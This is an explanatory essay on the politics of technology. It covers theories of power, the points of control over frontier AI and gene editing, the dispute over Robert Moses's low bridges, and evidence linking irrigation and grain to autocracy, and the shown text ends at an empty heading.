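# Technology as a political force: who controls AI and gene-editing tools, and what that control does to power

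## What does it mean to say that a technology is political?

The politics of technology is the study of how machines and techniques affect who holds power, and how people with power affect which machines and techniques get built. Its central, long-running dispute is whether a technology is only a tool, whose political effects come entirely from its users, or whether some technologies favour certain kinds of rule no matter who uses them. Frontier AI and gene editing have made this dispute more important. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, including models that their developers have not released. Gene editing means changing DNA at a chosen place in a living cell, most often with a method called CRISPR.

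This report uses "politics" as the American political theorist Langdon Winner did in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", to mean arrangements of power and authority among people and what people do within those arrangements. A factory has politics in this sense because a manager can dismiss a machinist but not vice versa. A technology is political if it helps to create, maintain or break such an arrangement, and Winner argued that some technologies do this by their nature.

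### Power and control

Authority is a recognised right to decide. Power is harder to define. In *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. In his example, a policeman who diverts traffic has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, because they would have done so anyway.

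Dahl also gave the idea a number. Let p₁ be the probability that B does the thing when A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it when A does not. The amount of A's power is then

M = p₁ − p₂

Suppose a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a teacher's threat to fail him raises that to 99%. The teacher's power over the student's holiday reading, M, is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.98. If the threat doesn't change the probability, M is zero and the teacher has no power over that reading. Dahl doubted that such numbers could rank people whose power covers different things. There is no common scale for comparing a professor who can bring ten students to a Friday examination with a police force that can deter half the illegal parkers nearby, or a company that runs an AI model with a university that holds a patent.

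In Dahl's view, power is a relation between people, so a machine cannot have any. But a machine can be part of the "base" of someone's power, Dahl's word for the resources a person can draw on. A base is inert until its holder uses it, for example to make a threat or a promise. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) reject this limit for AI, arguing in *The Digital Gorilla* that certain advanced systems are already centres of power in their own right.

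The social theorist Steven Lukes thought that the usual ways of studying power missed its quieter forms. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, two earlier critics of Dahl, had pointed out that powerful people can keep a grievance off the agenda so that it never comes to a vote. Lukes (2021), in *Power*, agrees and adds that people can also exercise power over others by shaping what those others want. His example comes from Dahl's own study of New Haven, where a small elite governed in the early nineteenth century and the populace shared its belief that it had a right to. A researcher looking for winners and losers would find no sign of power there, because there was no conflict to observe.

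This creates a difficulty, because people who seem content may simply be content. Lukes answers that claims about their real interests must rest on testable hypotheses, but concedes that any definition of power involves value judgements. Hannah Arendt and Talcott Parsons, for instance, understood power as something a group has when its members act together. Lukes objects that this definition covers "power to" but leaves out "power over". Both senses matter for technology. A cure for an inherited disease gives patients and doctors the power to do more, and it may also give someone power over them.

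In *States and Markets* (1988), quoted in Gwynn's *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, the British scholar of the world economy Susan Strange called structural power "the power to decide how things shall be done". Whoever has it sets the conditions under which states, companies and scientists must operate, without needing to give any of them orders. In one of Strange's examples, Lloyd's of London helped to establish an insurance market in which small insurers pass large risks on to bigger ones, and anyone who needs cover has to accept that arrangement.

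Strange traced structural power to control over security, production, credit and knowledge. Anyone who can limit access to knowledge or set the terms of that access holds power over knowledge, which Strange noted may lie partly outside the control of any state. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, applies the idea to AI and locates structural power in finance, supply chains, cloud platforms and technical standards, as well as in the ownership of models and data.

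Dahl was willing to use "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably. When discussing a technology, it helps to distinguish control, meaning the practical ability to decide who may build, use, change or stop it. Control in this sense is one possible base of power over people. It gives more power the more those people need the technology and the fewer alternatives they have.

### Three views of technology

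According to the neutral-tool view, a technology's users have politics but the technology itself does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* describes this as the thesis that technology is an instrument people can put to good or bad use. The slogan "guns don't kill people, people do" is the popular form of this view.

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society to fit it. Its most famous sentence comes from Karl Marx, who wrote in 1847 that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that scholars still disagree about whether Marx meant it that strictly.

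Social shaping is the view that social groups and their interests determine what form a technology takes and what it does. In *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, the sociologists Pinch and Bijker developed one version of this view from the history of the bicycle. They argued that different groups can see the same object differently until one interpretation prevails. For example, according to *The Social Construction*, a set of university lecture notes, Dunlop offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, which did not trouble sporting cyclists, but they came to accept it because it was faster.

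### What there is to control in frontier AI

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers start with numbers that do nothing useful and run a training program over enormous quantities of text, images and other data. The program has the model make a prediction, measures the error and adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this a vast number of times, until the numbers encode what the model can do. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable computers can run the model.

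Chips are therefore the first thing to control. Training an AI model takes a huge amount of simple arithmetic, and these specialised processors do thousands of operations at once. A manufacturer can choose who buys them, and a government can require a licence to export them.

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes mostly from large numbers of chips in data centres, which also need electricity, cooling and fast connections between machines. Somebody has to finance and build all of this. Every answer a model gives uses compute, so a group that stole a frontier model's weights would still need machines to run it for many users.

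An AI model's weights cost a great deal to produce and very little to copy. A developer can keep them secret or publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Publication is in practice irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies.

Developers that keep their models' weights secret usually sell access. The user's request goes to the company's servers (or a cloud provider's), the model runs there, and only the answer comes back, so the user never possesses any part of the model. The company can set a price, keep records, refuse some requests, restrict access for whole countries and close accounts.

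The rules that a model learns to follow are the least visible of these points of control. After the main training, developers train the model further, rewarding some kinds of answer and discouraging others, often guided by a written set of principles. This determines which requests the model will refuse, how it handles contested subjects and whose instructions it puts first when they conflict. Each of these decisions affects every user at once. This comes close to what Lukes had in mind, since a system that many people consult can affect which options they hear about before they form a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar concern about personalised digital services, whose influence on users is often effective and hard to see. However, someone who holds the weights can remove many of these rules by retraining the model.

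### What there is to control in gene editing

CRISPR began as a bacterial defence against viruses, and in 2012 researchers showed how to turn it into a programmable tool. The common version pairs Cas9, a protein that cuts DNA, with a guide, a short strand of RNA (a chemical relative of DNA). Scientists write about 20 letters of the guide to match the DNA they want to cut.

Cas9 attaches to DNA at a particular short sequence and separates the two strands. If its guide RNA pairs with the exposed strand, the protein cuts both strands. Otherwise it normally lets go, although it sometimes cuts at a near match, which is one of the method's main risks. After a cut, the cell repairs the break. It may rejoin the ends and lose or gain a few DNA letters, which often disables the gene, or it may copy in a new sequence from a template that the scientist has supplied. Newer versions can change letters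 without cutting both strands. To target another gene, a laboratory keeps the same protein and writes a new guide, which is why the method spread so quickly.

How a gene edit affects other people depends on which cells are changed. Somatic editing changes non-reproductive cells, so the change ends with the patient. In the first approved CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, doctors collect a patient's blood-forming cells, a manufacturer edits them, and the doctors put them back. Germline editing changes eggs, sperm or embryos, so the change passes to descendants, who cannot consent to it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos.

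A gene drive is a genetic change built to spread through a wild population faster than normal inheritance allows. An animal that carries an ordinary gene on one of its two matching chromosomes passes it to about half its offspring. A CRISPR gene drive includes the instructions for making Cas9 and its guide. In the cells that produce eggs or sperm, Cas9 and the guide cut the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive across. Nearly all the offspring can then inherit the drive, and the copying happens again in the next generation. The method suits species that reproduce sexually and quickly, such as mosquitoes. A drive released in mosquitoes affects the people who live among them, even if those people have never dealt with the laboratory that built it.

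The points of control come at different stages:

- Patents let their holders exclude others from using an invention, country by country and for a limited time. A holder can license a method widely, sell exclusive rights to one company or refuse.
- Materials include the Cas9 protein, guides, cell lines and the chemical packages that carry an editor into a cell. Suppliers and repositories decide whom they will serve.
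- Made-to-order DNA comes from companies that build a physical strand from a sequence the customer sends them. A supplier can check both the sequence and the customer before shipping, though a laboratory with its own DNA-writing machine can avoid that check.
- Clinical approval is the decision of a regulator to allow a trial in patients or the sale of a treatment. It has no direct hold on work that never seeks approval.
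- Manufacture means producing an edited product to a medical standard, again and again. For treatments that use a patient's own cells, each patient is in effect a separate batch.

An ordinary biology laboratory can edit cells in a dish, but a company that wants to treat patients has to pass nearly every item on the list.

### Owning, using and stopping

The question of who "controls" a technology often combines three questions: who owns it, who can use it, and who can stop its use. Each may have a different answer. The developer of a closed AI model owns the weights and can cut off subscribers who use the model, while a court or government may be able to stop the developer. The developer of an open-weight model may keep its copyright and attach conditions to the licence, but anyone with adequate hardware can use the model, and once copies have spread, nobody can reliably stop them all from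 being used.

In medicine, the roles are divided further. A university may own the patent behind a gene therapy, a company may hold the licence and make the product, and a hospital may treat the patients. A regulator can halt the treatment throughout its jurisdiction without owning any part of it. A single laboratory could release a gene drive, and perhaps no owner or government could then recall it unless its designers had built in some limit.

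Wide use is therefore weak evidence of shared control. Herrera points out that a country can adopt AI throughout its industries while others control the underlying finance, infrastructure and technology. Those who can cut off access can also influence users without doing so. A customer or government that expects to lose access may change its behaviour in advance, leaving no refusal or shutdown for outsiders to observe.

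## Are some technologies political by nature?

Winner's essay makes two claims that need different evidence, though readers often merge them. The first is that people can settle a political dispute by the way they design a machine, a road or a factory. The second is that some technologies, which Winner called inherently political, require a particular arrangement of power, or are strongly compatible with one, whatever design people choose. A reader can accept the first claim and reject the second.

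In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1986) proposed studying technical objects themselves as well as the social and economic systems around them. He conceded to sceptics that only people have politics, and that blaming steel or transistors for oppression can hide the people responsible for it. Social scientists therefore tend to focus on the system around a device, which Winner thought a sound corrective to technological determinism. Taken literally, though, this approach implies that technical things do not matter, and that a historian who has found out who was behind a machine has nothing left to explain.

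This was an unusual position in 1980. In the preface to a 2020 edition of his book, which Loeb reviewed in *Does Facebook Have Politics?*, Winner joked that his "once bizarre heresy" had become "a weary truism". That fairly describes how scholars now treat the claim about design, but they still dispute the claim about inherent politics.

### Settling a dispute by design

Winner's argument about design has four steps:

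1. Most technologies could take several workable forms.
2. The forms differ in whom they help, whom they exclude and who ends up giving the orders.
3. The people involved in choosing a form have unequal power and unequal awareness of what is at stake.
4. The choice soon becomes hard to reverse, because money, equipment and habits build up around it.

He concluded that introducing a technology is like passing a law, because it sets a framework that people may live within for generations. It therefore deserves similar scrutiny.

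His clearest case of a deliberate choice comes from the historian Robert Ozanne. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, whose Chicago factory made reaping machines, was fighting the National Union of Iron Molders. He added pneumatic moulding machines to his foundry at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines were new and largely untested, but unskilled men could operate them. McCormick saw them as a way to "weed out the bad element among the men", meaning the skilled workers who had organised the union. They made worse castings at a higher cost. McCormick abandoned them after three years, but by then he had destroyed the union.

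Efficiency cannot explain that purchase, but a defender of the neutral-tool view can, because McCormick used the machine as a weapon in a labour dispute. Winner's point was that the political effect came from the machine's design, which did not require a skilled moulder, rather than from its official use, which was to make castings.

The mechanical tomato harvester favored large farms without anyone intending to harm small ones. Researchers at the University of California developed it, starting in the late 1940s. It cuts the plants, shakes the fruit loose and finishes a row in a single pass, whereas pickers had gone through the fields three or four times. Because the machine handles fruit roughly, researchers also bred tougher tomatoes, which were less tasty. The harvester cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand, but each machine cost more than $50,000,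 so only large farms could use one.

California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, although the state's output rose substantially. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs in the industry. Comparing the number of growers before and after mechanisation doesn't show how many small farms would have closed anyway, but the price of the machine is a plausible reason for the decline.

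William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the harvester's developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner blamed a long-standing pattern in which publicly funded agricultural research favoured big agricultural businesses. A legal aid group representing farm workers sued the university, alleging that it spent tax money to benefit a few private interests. The university denied the charge and said that accepting it would mean giving up all research with any practical use.

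Neglect can have similar results. In the 1970s disabled Americans pointed out how many buses, buildings and pavements shut them out of public life. Few designers intended this, and many of the objects could be redesigned once people noticed the problem. Winner also cited the historian David Noble, who compared two kinds of automated machine tool. They had similar basic components, but the choice between them greatly affected the balance of power between managers and workers. Because an alternative was available in each case, these examples support the claim about design but cannot support the claim about inherent politics.

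### The bridges of Robert Moses

Winner's most famous example is also his most doubtful. Robert Moses built many of New York's roads, parks and bridges between the 1920s and the 1970s. About two hundred overpasses cross his parkways on Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner wrote that Moses had them built low to keep out buses, which were twelve feet tall. In his account, white people with cars could drive to Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park, but poor and Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport could not use the parkways to get there. The concrete overpasses would continue to keep buses out after Moses was gone.

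Winner took the story from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Caro's main witness was Sidney Shapiro, an engineer and close associate of Moses. Shapiro said Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. According to a *Washington Post* fact-check quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Robert Moses Bridge Story Debunked*, Caro's notes list Shapiro as the only source for that order. Shapiro gave Caro about 100 hours of interviews on condition that nothing be used until he died, which was in 1972.

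The other witness, the regional planner Lee Koppelman, noticed decades later how low the bridges were. He measured one with a yardstick, found it was eleven feet high at the kerb, and concluded that Moses had meant to stop buses, though he was guessing at the motive.

Caro had other evidence of Moses's attitude, including his veto of a proposed railway branch to Jones Beach. In a passage of the biography quoted in NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, Caro also wrote that buses needed permits to enter state parks, and that Black groups who chartered buses found permits very hard to get. He relied on two former city lawyers for the account of the permits, so that part of the story does not depend on Shapiro.

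In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the German sociologist Joerges disputed the facts of the story. The parkways were never the only way to reach the beaches. A railway had linked Manhattan and Long Island since 1877, and many ordinary roads ran alongside and across the parkways. More importantly, parkways throughout the United States were closed to trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles. This practice dated from the nineteenth century, when planners thought of a parkway as a long, thin park for light carriages. Joerges found one exception from the period, a parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, where bus companies won access after a heated debate.

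American civil engineers told Joerges in letters that Moses had little reason to pay for higher bridges if buses could not legally use the parkways. Joerges concluded that Moses had done nothing different from other parks commissioners, though he still called him an "undemocratic scoundrel" and a "structural racist". A high fare can also exclude people, whatever the height of the bridges. Joerges quoted a 1951 report in which Moses wrote that the 80-cent one-way fare was keeping low-income families away from the beach.

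Caro later gave a version of Shapiro's account that partly fits this. In an interview quoted in the blog post *Robert Moses Is A Racist Whatever* (2022), he recalled Shapiro saying that Moses had legislation passed to ban buses from the parkways because he did not want poor people, especially poor people of colour, at Jones Beach. This would make the ban itself part of the plan. But other parkways had the same ban, so it is poor evidence of a special motive. While the ban was in force, the low bridges could have blocked only buses that were already breaking the law.

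In the opinion article *Buttigieg's 'Systemic Racism' Claim Is the Leftist Myth About Robert Moses*, the historian Cannato cites a bus company's 1937 timetable listing several daily routes from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach. He also notes that fewer than 5% of the city's residents were Black in 1930, so a barrier to buses would mostly have excluded white workers. That weakens Winner's claim about race more than his claim about class.

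The strongest evidence on the other side came from Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University who had doubted the story. He compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of roughly the same era and found that the Southern State bridges were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism reports that their eastbound clearance averaged 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, and that four were below eight feet. Campanella concluded that Shapiro had been right.

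Campanella's measurements undermine Joerges's claim that Moses built like everyone else, but they are less informative about the effect on buses. The historian Peter Shulman replied, in an email quoted by Outside the Beltway, that buses today are about 118 inches tall. Even on the Saw Mill Parkway, where the bridges were the highest in Campanella's comparison at an average of 123.2 inches, the safe clearance would be too low for them. If buses in Moses's day were twelve feet tall, as Winner wrote, they could not have fitted under an average bridge on any road Campanella compared.

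Kenneth Jackson, a historian of New York, rejects Caro's account. In History News Network's *Fact Check*, an excerpt from the *Washington Post* article, he cites the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, who said that their height was due to cost. Lower bridges are generally cheaper, so Campanella's measurements fit both explanations. Shapiro's testimony and the unusually low bridges make it plausible that Moses wanted to stop buses. The evidence that the bridges themselves kept many people from the beach is much weaker.

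Two British sociologists, Woolgar and Cooper (1999), thought that Joerges had asked the wrong question, and replied to him in the same journal issue with *Do artefacts have ambivalence?* In passages that Joerges quotes, they call the bridge story "a form of urban legend" that nobody can ever bring to a conclusion, and warn that siding with him would imply that someone had established Moses's true intentions. Joerges (1999) answered in *Scams Cannot be Busted* that the story has a known author and documents behind it, which urban legends lack. He denied offering a definitive version, and said he had carefully chosen revisionist sources to argue against theories in which builders control what happens to society.

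Joerges also expected scholars to cite the story less in future, but it has continued to circulate. Pete Buttigieg, then the US transportation secretary, repeated a version of it at a press conference, which led the *Washington Post* to look into it.

If the story about Moses's bridges is false, Winner loses his one example that combined a political intention, a political effect and a structure that would last for generations. McCormick's machines had the intention and the effect, but they were gone in three years. The tomato harvester had a large and lasting effect, but no one intended it. Those two cases are enough to support the claim that a design can shift power between groups. They give less support to the idea that a ruler can rely on a structure to carry out his wishes after his death. The claim that some technologies are inherently political never depended on the bridges, because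 Moses could easily have built them higher.

### Where does the political effect come from?

The dispute over the bridges is partly about facts, but critics also object that Winner attributed politics to the bridges themselves. The American philosopher Joseph Pitt has defended a version of the neutral-tool view in which only people, not artefacts, hold values. On this view, the plans for an overpass show its dimensions and materials, and any politics belongs to the person who ordered its height.

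Winner replied that talking only about tools and their uses leaves out what a design does before anyone uses it. A wheelchair user, for example, cannot use a flight of steps at all, well or badly. A defender of neutrality can accept this and hold the person who chose the steps responsible. Both sides then agree that people made the choice and that the structure continues to limit others, so much of the remaining disagreement is over the word "political". The disagreement is about more than the word if every workable version of a technology needs the same arrangement of power, because a designer with different values could not avoid that arrangement.

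Joerges argued that built spaces represent rights of control, which determine who may legitimately use them and which change over time. He thought constraints on who can pass through a space rarely depend on its physical form, except in trivial ways. The parkways fit this argument well, since the rule against buses was mainly what kept them out. But physical form can matter even when a rule has the same effect, because it makes the exclusion harder to reverse. A legislature can repeal a rule in a day, while replacing two hundred bridges takes years and a great deal of money.

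Social constructivists, who hold a form of the social shaping view, object to how Winner described effects. One of them, Steve Woolgar, complained in a 1991 paper that Joerges discusses that stories like the one about the bridges treat one contestable account of the outcome as definitive. He had a point about the bridges. Winner presented the exclusion of Black and poor visitors as a plain result of the bridges' height, and later writers repeated the story with their own additions. In one German retelling, Moses became an architect and the parkways the only route to the beaches.

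Winner answered the constructivists in a 1993 article, "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". According to *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026), he accepted that constructivists had opened up technologies and shown the social groups at work inside them, but found the opened box "a remarkably hollow one". He objected that they were unwilling to judge whether a technology was good or bad and neglected larger questions about how technology changes human life.

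This complaint is about what scholars should study, and it does not show that Woolgar was wrong about how uncertain the effects are. The bridge dispute offers a better reply. Campanella recorded the clearances, and the results changed his mind about a story he had doubted. A low bridge stays the same height however people interpret its meaning. NYC Urbanism mentions a bus full of high-school students that crashed into one of the Southern State bridges.

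The French sociologist Bruno Latour took objects as seriously as Winner did, but he thought their effects depended on how they were connected to other things and people. In an example that Brey (2005) takes from him, hotels attach a heavy weight to the room key so that guests will leave it at the desk. The weight works only if guests dislike carrying it. In another of Latour's examples, retold by Joerges, an automatic door-closer makes life difficult for small children, old people and anyone carrying parcels, even a millionaire.

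Latour's approach improves the account of the bridges, because their height mattered only in combination with the height of buses, the rule against commercial vehicles, the price of cars and the missing railway branch. If the branch had been built, the bridges' height would have mattered much less to people without cars. Winner also allowed for circumstances, writing that a ship at sea may need a captain and an obedient crew, but one tied up at the dock needs only a caretaker. His claim about inherent politics is therefore best understood as a claim about a technology in operation, with the people and equipment needed to run it. Latour's challenge is that people might connect the same parts differently.

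Coeckelbergh argued in *The Public Thing* (2009) that following Latour in treating objects as members of society would mean redefining the social, and could take away our metaphysical basis for believing in the absolute dignity of human beings. But we can accept that objects' effects depend on their surroundings without granting objects a status like that of people.

Longo and Coeckelbergh think that both Winner's followers and his critics have read him too narrowly, as a writer about particular objects and their direct effects. They point to another of his essays, "Technologies as Forms of Life", in which he argued that telephones, cars and electric light become so much part of life that people can hardly imagine living without them. They combine this with Hannah Arendt's idea that a shared world of lasting objects both connects and separates people, as a table does for the people sitting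 around it. On this reading, the bridges stopped buses and also helped to build a world in which segregation seemed normal.

The reading depends on the bridges being durable, which leads Longo and Coeckelbergh to contrast them with social media algorithms. Machine-learning systems keep adjusting to their users' behaviour, so nobody can examine a fixed design as one might examine an overpass. Longo and Coeckelbergh accept that platforms also have stable features, such as their moderation policies. The contrast is useful because it suggests that anyone who wants to know who benefits from a system that keeps changing has to keep checking. Their use of the bridges is less convincing, because they take the story of racial exclusion as given and describe the bridges as requiring certain political relationships, although Winner had used them as an example of a design that could have been different.

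### Technologies that seem to need a certain kind of power

The idea that certain kinds of technology suit certain kinds of rule is older than Winner's essay. In the early 1960s the historian Lewis Mumford wrote that authoritarian and democratic technologies had existed side by side since late neolithic times. He described authoritarian technology as centred on large systems and immensely powerful but unstable, and democratic technology as centred on people and relatively weak but resourceful and durable. Opponents of nuclear power made a similar argument in the 1970s. The environmentalist Denis Hayes wrote that relying safely on nuclear power as the main source of energy might be possible only in a totalitarian state.

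Friedrich Engels made a more careful argument in 1872, in an essay against anarchists who wanted to abolish all authority. He asked them to suppose that the revolution had happened and workers owned the factories. In a cotton mill, the thread would still have to pass through a series of operations timed by the steam engine, so workers would have to keep regular hours and follow the directions of whoever was in charge, or production would stop. Engels found the same need on railways and on ships at sea, and concluded that authority arises from the material conditions of production under any social system.

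Karl Marx argued in *Capital* that modern industry was making the old division of labour technically unnecessary, and that capitalism kept it going in a worse form. So he and Friedrich Engels, the two founders of Marxism, disagreed about whether factory hierarchy came from the machinery or from its owners.

The business historian Alfred Chandler supplied much more evidence for a view like Engels's. In *The Visible Hand* (1977) he argued that running trains safely and regularly over long distances, and maintaining the track, stations and rolling stock, required a large administrative organisation. Railway companies appointed managers for each region, with middle and top executives to coordinate them. The small family firm, which had dominated business until then, usually could not handle the work. Chandler wrote that the operation of the railways "demanded" the first administrative hierarchies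 in American business.

Winner introduced two distinctions to sort out such arguments. A technology may *require* a certain arrangement of power, in the way that a car requires wheels, or it may only be *strongly compatible* with one. And the arrangement may be *internal*, among the people who operate the technology, or *external*, in the society around them. Together they give four possibilities:

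| | Internal: among those who run the technology | External: in the wider society |
|---|---|---|
| **Required** | Engels's cotton mill: fixed hours and obedience to those in charge. Chandler's railways, in Chandler's own view: a hierarchy of managers. The atom bomb: a strict chain of command. | Plutonium fuel, if its critics are right: surveillance and emergency powers. |
| **Strongly compatible** | Chandler's railways, in Winner's more cautious view: hierarchy is a good fit, but perhaps not the only one. | Solar power, in its advocates' view: local control, equality and democracy. |

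The atom bomb was Winner's most confident example. Because the weapon is so lethal, he argued, its holders must keep it under a centralised and rigid chain of command, closed to any influence that might make its use unpredictable. This holds for democracies and dictatorships alike. A democracy therefore has to stop the habits of nuclear command from spreading into the rest of its government.

Solar power belongs at the other end of the table. Its advocates argued that it makes technical sense to build solar equipment in many small, scattered installations, and that communities can understand and manage it better than a large central power station. They did not say that solar power required democracy. Winner was sympathetic but unconvinced. He expected the social effects of renewable energy to depend on the equipment and institutions people chose, which would make the politics of solar power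 a matter of design.

Winner's categories leave a large gap between technologies that require a particular arrangement of power and those that fit it well. Longo and Coeckelbergh cite Jenny Davis's finer scale, which distinguishes objects that demand or refuse an action from those that request, encourage, discourage or allow it. The effect can vary from person to person. A low bridge, for example, allows people in cars to pass but refuses people on buses. Similarly, a technology might make central control easier without making other arrangements impossible.

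### What does "practically necessary" mean?

The strong form of the claim about inherent politics is a short argument:

1. A society wants to run a technology to a certain standard of safety or reliability.
2. It cannot meet that standard unless people accept a particular arrangement of power.
3. So if it adopts the technology, it must accept that arrangement.

The argument depends on the second step. Winner used "required" to mean practically necessary, not logically necessary. A railway run by a mass meeting of passengers is not a contradiction, but he would say that its trains would not run properly. The second step is therefore a claim about what would happen under other arrangements, and people can support or challenge it with evidence.

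Chandler showed that small family firms could not usually run a large railway, but this does not rule out an organisation in which workers elect the managers or teams make many of the decisions. Winner noted that people often cite assembly teams in the Swedish car industry and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as evidence for such alternatives. He left the question open, and said only that large technical systems were in fact highly compatible with central, hierarchical management.

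Engels's argument has a similar weakness. He made a good case that people who work around one steam engine must coordinate, and that somebody has to settle when work begins. But the engine does not determine who that person is, how long they hold the position or whether the workers can remove them. A boss appointed by the owner and a manager elected by the workforce could both keep the mill running. Both mills would contain authority, as Engels argued, but their politics would be very different.

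The standard in the first step is also open to argument. An arrangement may be necessary for the highest possible output but not for a slightly lower one, which workers might accept in exchange for more say. Winner therefore held that the question was not solely empirical. Someone has to weigh the case for smooth operation against other moral claims, such as a worker's right to take part in decisions. A claim that AI or gene editing must remain under the control of a few likewise needs a stated standard and a comparison with the alternatives.

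The atom bomb passes these tests better than the factory does. One unauthorised explosion would be a catastrophe, so almost nobody would accept a looser system of control, even one that worked nearly all the time. But this argument covers only internal relations, meaning how the people who run the weapons are organised. A strict chain of command can answer to an elected government, so it doesn't follow that a country with nuclear weapons must become authoritarian.

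Winner needed to link the internal organization of technical systems to politics outside them before he could reach a conclusion about society as a whole. He cited a study by Leonard Silk and David Vogel, who found that American business leaders were impatient with the principle of one person, one vote, and saw the firm's authority structure as a model for the rest of society. Winner called such findings "far from conclusive". The executives might also have held these opinions before they ran companies.

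Plutonium fuel links technology to politics more directly. Reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, and in the 1970s the nuclear industry was considering recycling it as fuel when uranium ran short. The legal scholar Russell Ayres argued in 1975 that widespread recycling would endanger civil liberties. It would put more plutonium into circulation, where terrorists or criminals might steal it. To prevent theft, governments could use background checks, informers, wiretapping and secret surveillance on both nuclear workers and ordinary citizens. If someone did steal plutonium, Ayres thought, the case for "turning the country upside down" to find it would be overwhelming. He expected growing pressure to remove the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive.

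A reactor can run on plutonium without wiretaps. The pressure for surveillance comes from a judgement that the risk of theft is intolerable and a belief that milder measures would not reduce it enough. Better physical protection might change that belief. A country could also accept some risk to protect its citizens' rights, or choose not to recycle plutonium. Ayres described a serious danger, but he was predicting how officials and the public would respond to fear, which does not establish that plutonium fuel requires a police state.

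Winner partly accepted this. He wrote that nothing is "required" in an absolute sense in a world where people make and maintain the systems. But he worried that once a society has built its power plants, reasons for adapting social life to them appear very quickly, and anyone who objects looks like a dreamer. He wrote that calling a technology inherently political often means saying that reasons of practical necessity have tended to eclipse other moral and political reasons.

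That claim is much weaker than the one about the bomb, because it describes what people come to believe about a technology, and they may be mistaken. Winner gave the example of someone who asks for more justice or equality at work and is told that this is "no way to run a railroad". If the answer is true, the railway limits the politics that are possible on it. If it is false but widely believed, the managers keep their power because people believe it.

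## Has technology changed who holds power in the past?

Economists and political scientists have tried to measure whether technologies limited the politics around them in the past. The main obstacle is that societies choose their technologies. An autocrat may dig canals or buy cameras because he is already an autocrat, so finding more canals and cameras in autocracies is weak evidence of their political effects. The better studies use factors unrelated to politics, such as climate, terrain or thunderstorms, that made a technology more useful or available in some places. They then compare political outcomes there with those elsewhere.

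### Water and grain

In his 1957 book *Oriental Despotism*, the historian Karl Wittfogel argued that large irrigation works needed a central bureaucracy to build and run them. Engels had made the same kind of argument about the cotton mill. In *Irrigation and Autocracy* (2017), Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender tested whether irrigation is still associated with autocracy.

In an earlier version of the paper, Bentzen and colleagues explained that they measured how much irrigation could raise crop yields in a place, given its geography, rather than how much farmers there actually irrigated. The result therefore cannot be explained by autocrats digging more canals. Countries whose farming depended on irrigation scored about six points lower than countries with rain-fed farming on a scale of democracy that runs from −10 to +10. Researchers commonly count a score of 6 or more as democratic, so six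 points can separate a democracy from a regime in the middle of the scale.

*Irrigation and Autocracy* offers a different explanation from Wittfogel's. It argues that irrigation in dry areas let landed elites monopolise the water and the land worth farming, which made them powerful enough to resist democracy. Consistent with this, landholding was more unequal in places that depended on irrigation, both in modern countries and in premodern societies that ethnographers surveyed.

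The main weakness is that dry countries differ from wet ones in more than their farming. Several in the Middle East and North Africa have oil, for example, which may also help autocrats. The researchers found similar results when they compared regions within the same country, which removes differences in national history but not every difference between a dry region and a wet one. Wingender told ScienceNordic that North African countries are much less democratic than European ones largely because of their historical agriculture. An average across many countries is not enough to support that claim about one region. Even if irrigation makes autocracy more likely, it does not require it. Around Valencia, in Spain, farmers have for centuries elected the officials who share out canal water.

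Grain may have changed who held power even earlier. In *The Origin of the State*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022) argue that the first states formed where food was easy to take from farmers. Cereals ripen together and farmers must store them, so a tax collector knows when to come and what to look for. Cassava is harder to tax because it can stay in the ground until a family needs it, and it rots soon after they dig it up. The conventional account instead holds that the first states arose because farming produced more food than farmers needed, and the surplus supported rulers and officials.

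To test this, they used several datasets covering several thousand years, including ethnographers' records of how many layers of authority stood above the local community. They compared places by how much more food farmers could get from cereals than from roots and tubers. They also used the period after 1492, when ships carried crops between the Americas and the rest of the world, changing what farmers could grow for reasons that had little to do with local politics. Growing cereals led to more hierarchy, but the researchers found no similar effect from more productive land. According to *The Origin of the State*, societies that lived on roots or tubers had about as much hierarchy as societies that did not farm. In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar called productive tubers "a curse of plenty", because they prevented states from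 emerging and so held back economic development.

The evidence depends on crop suitability affecting hierarchy in no other way. But grain is also easier to trade than cassava, and trade may have encouraged hierarchy too. Failing to find an effect of productivity also doesn't establish that there is none. Still, the two studies suggest a similar mechanism, in which technology mattered because it made it easier for a few people to seize or withhold something that everyone else needed.

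### Railways and mass armies

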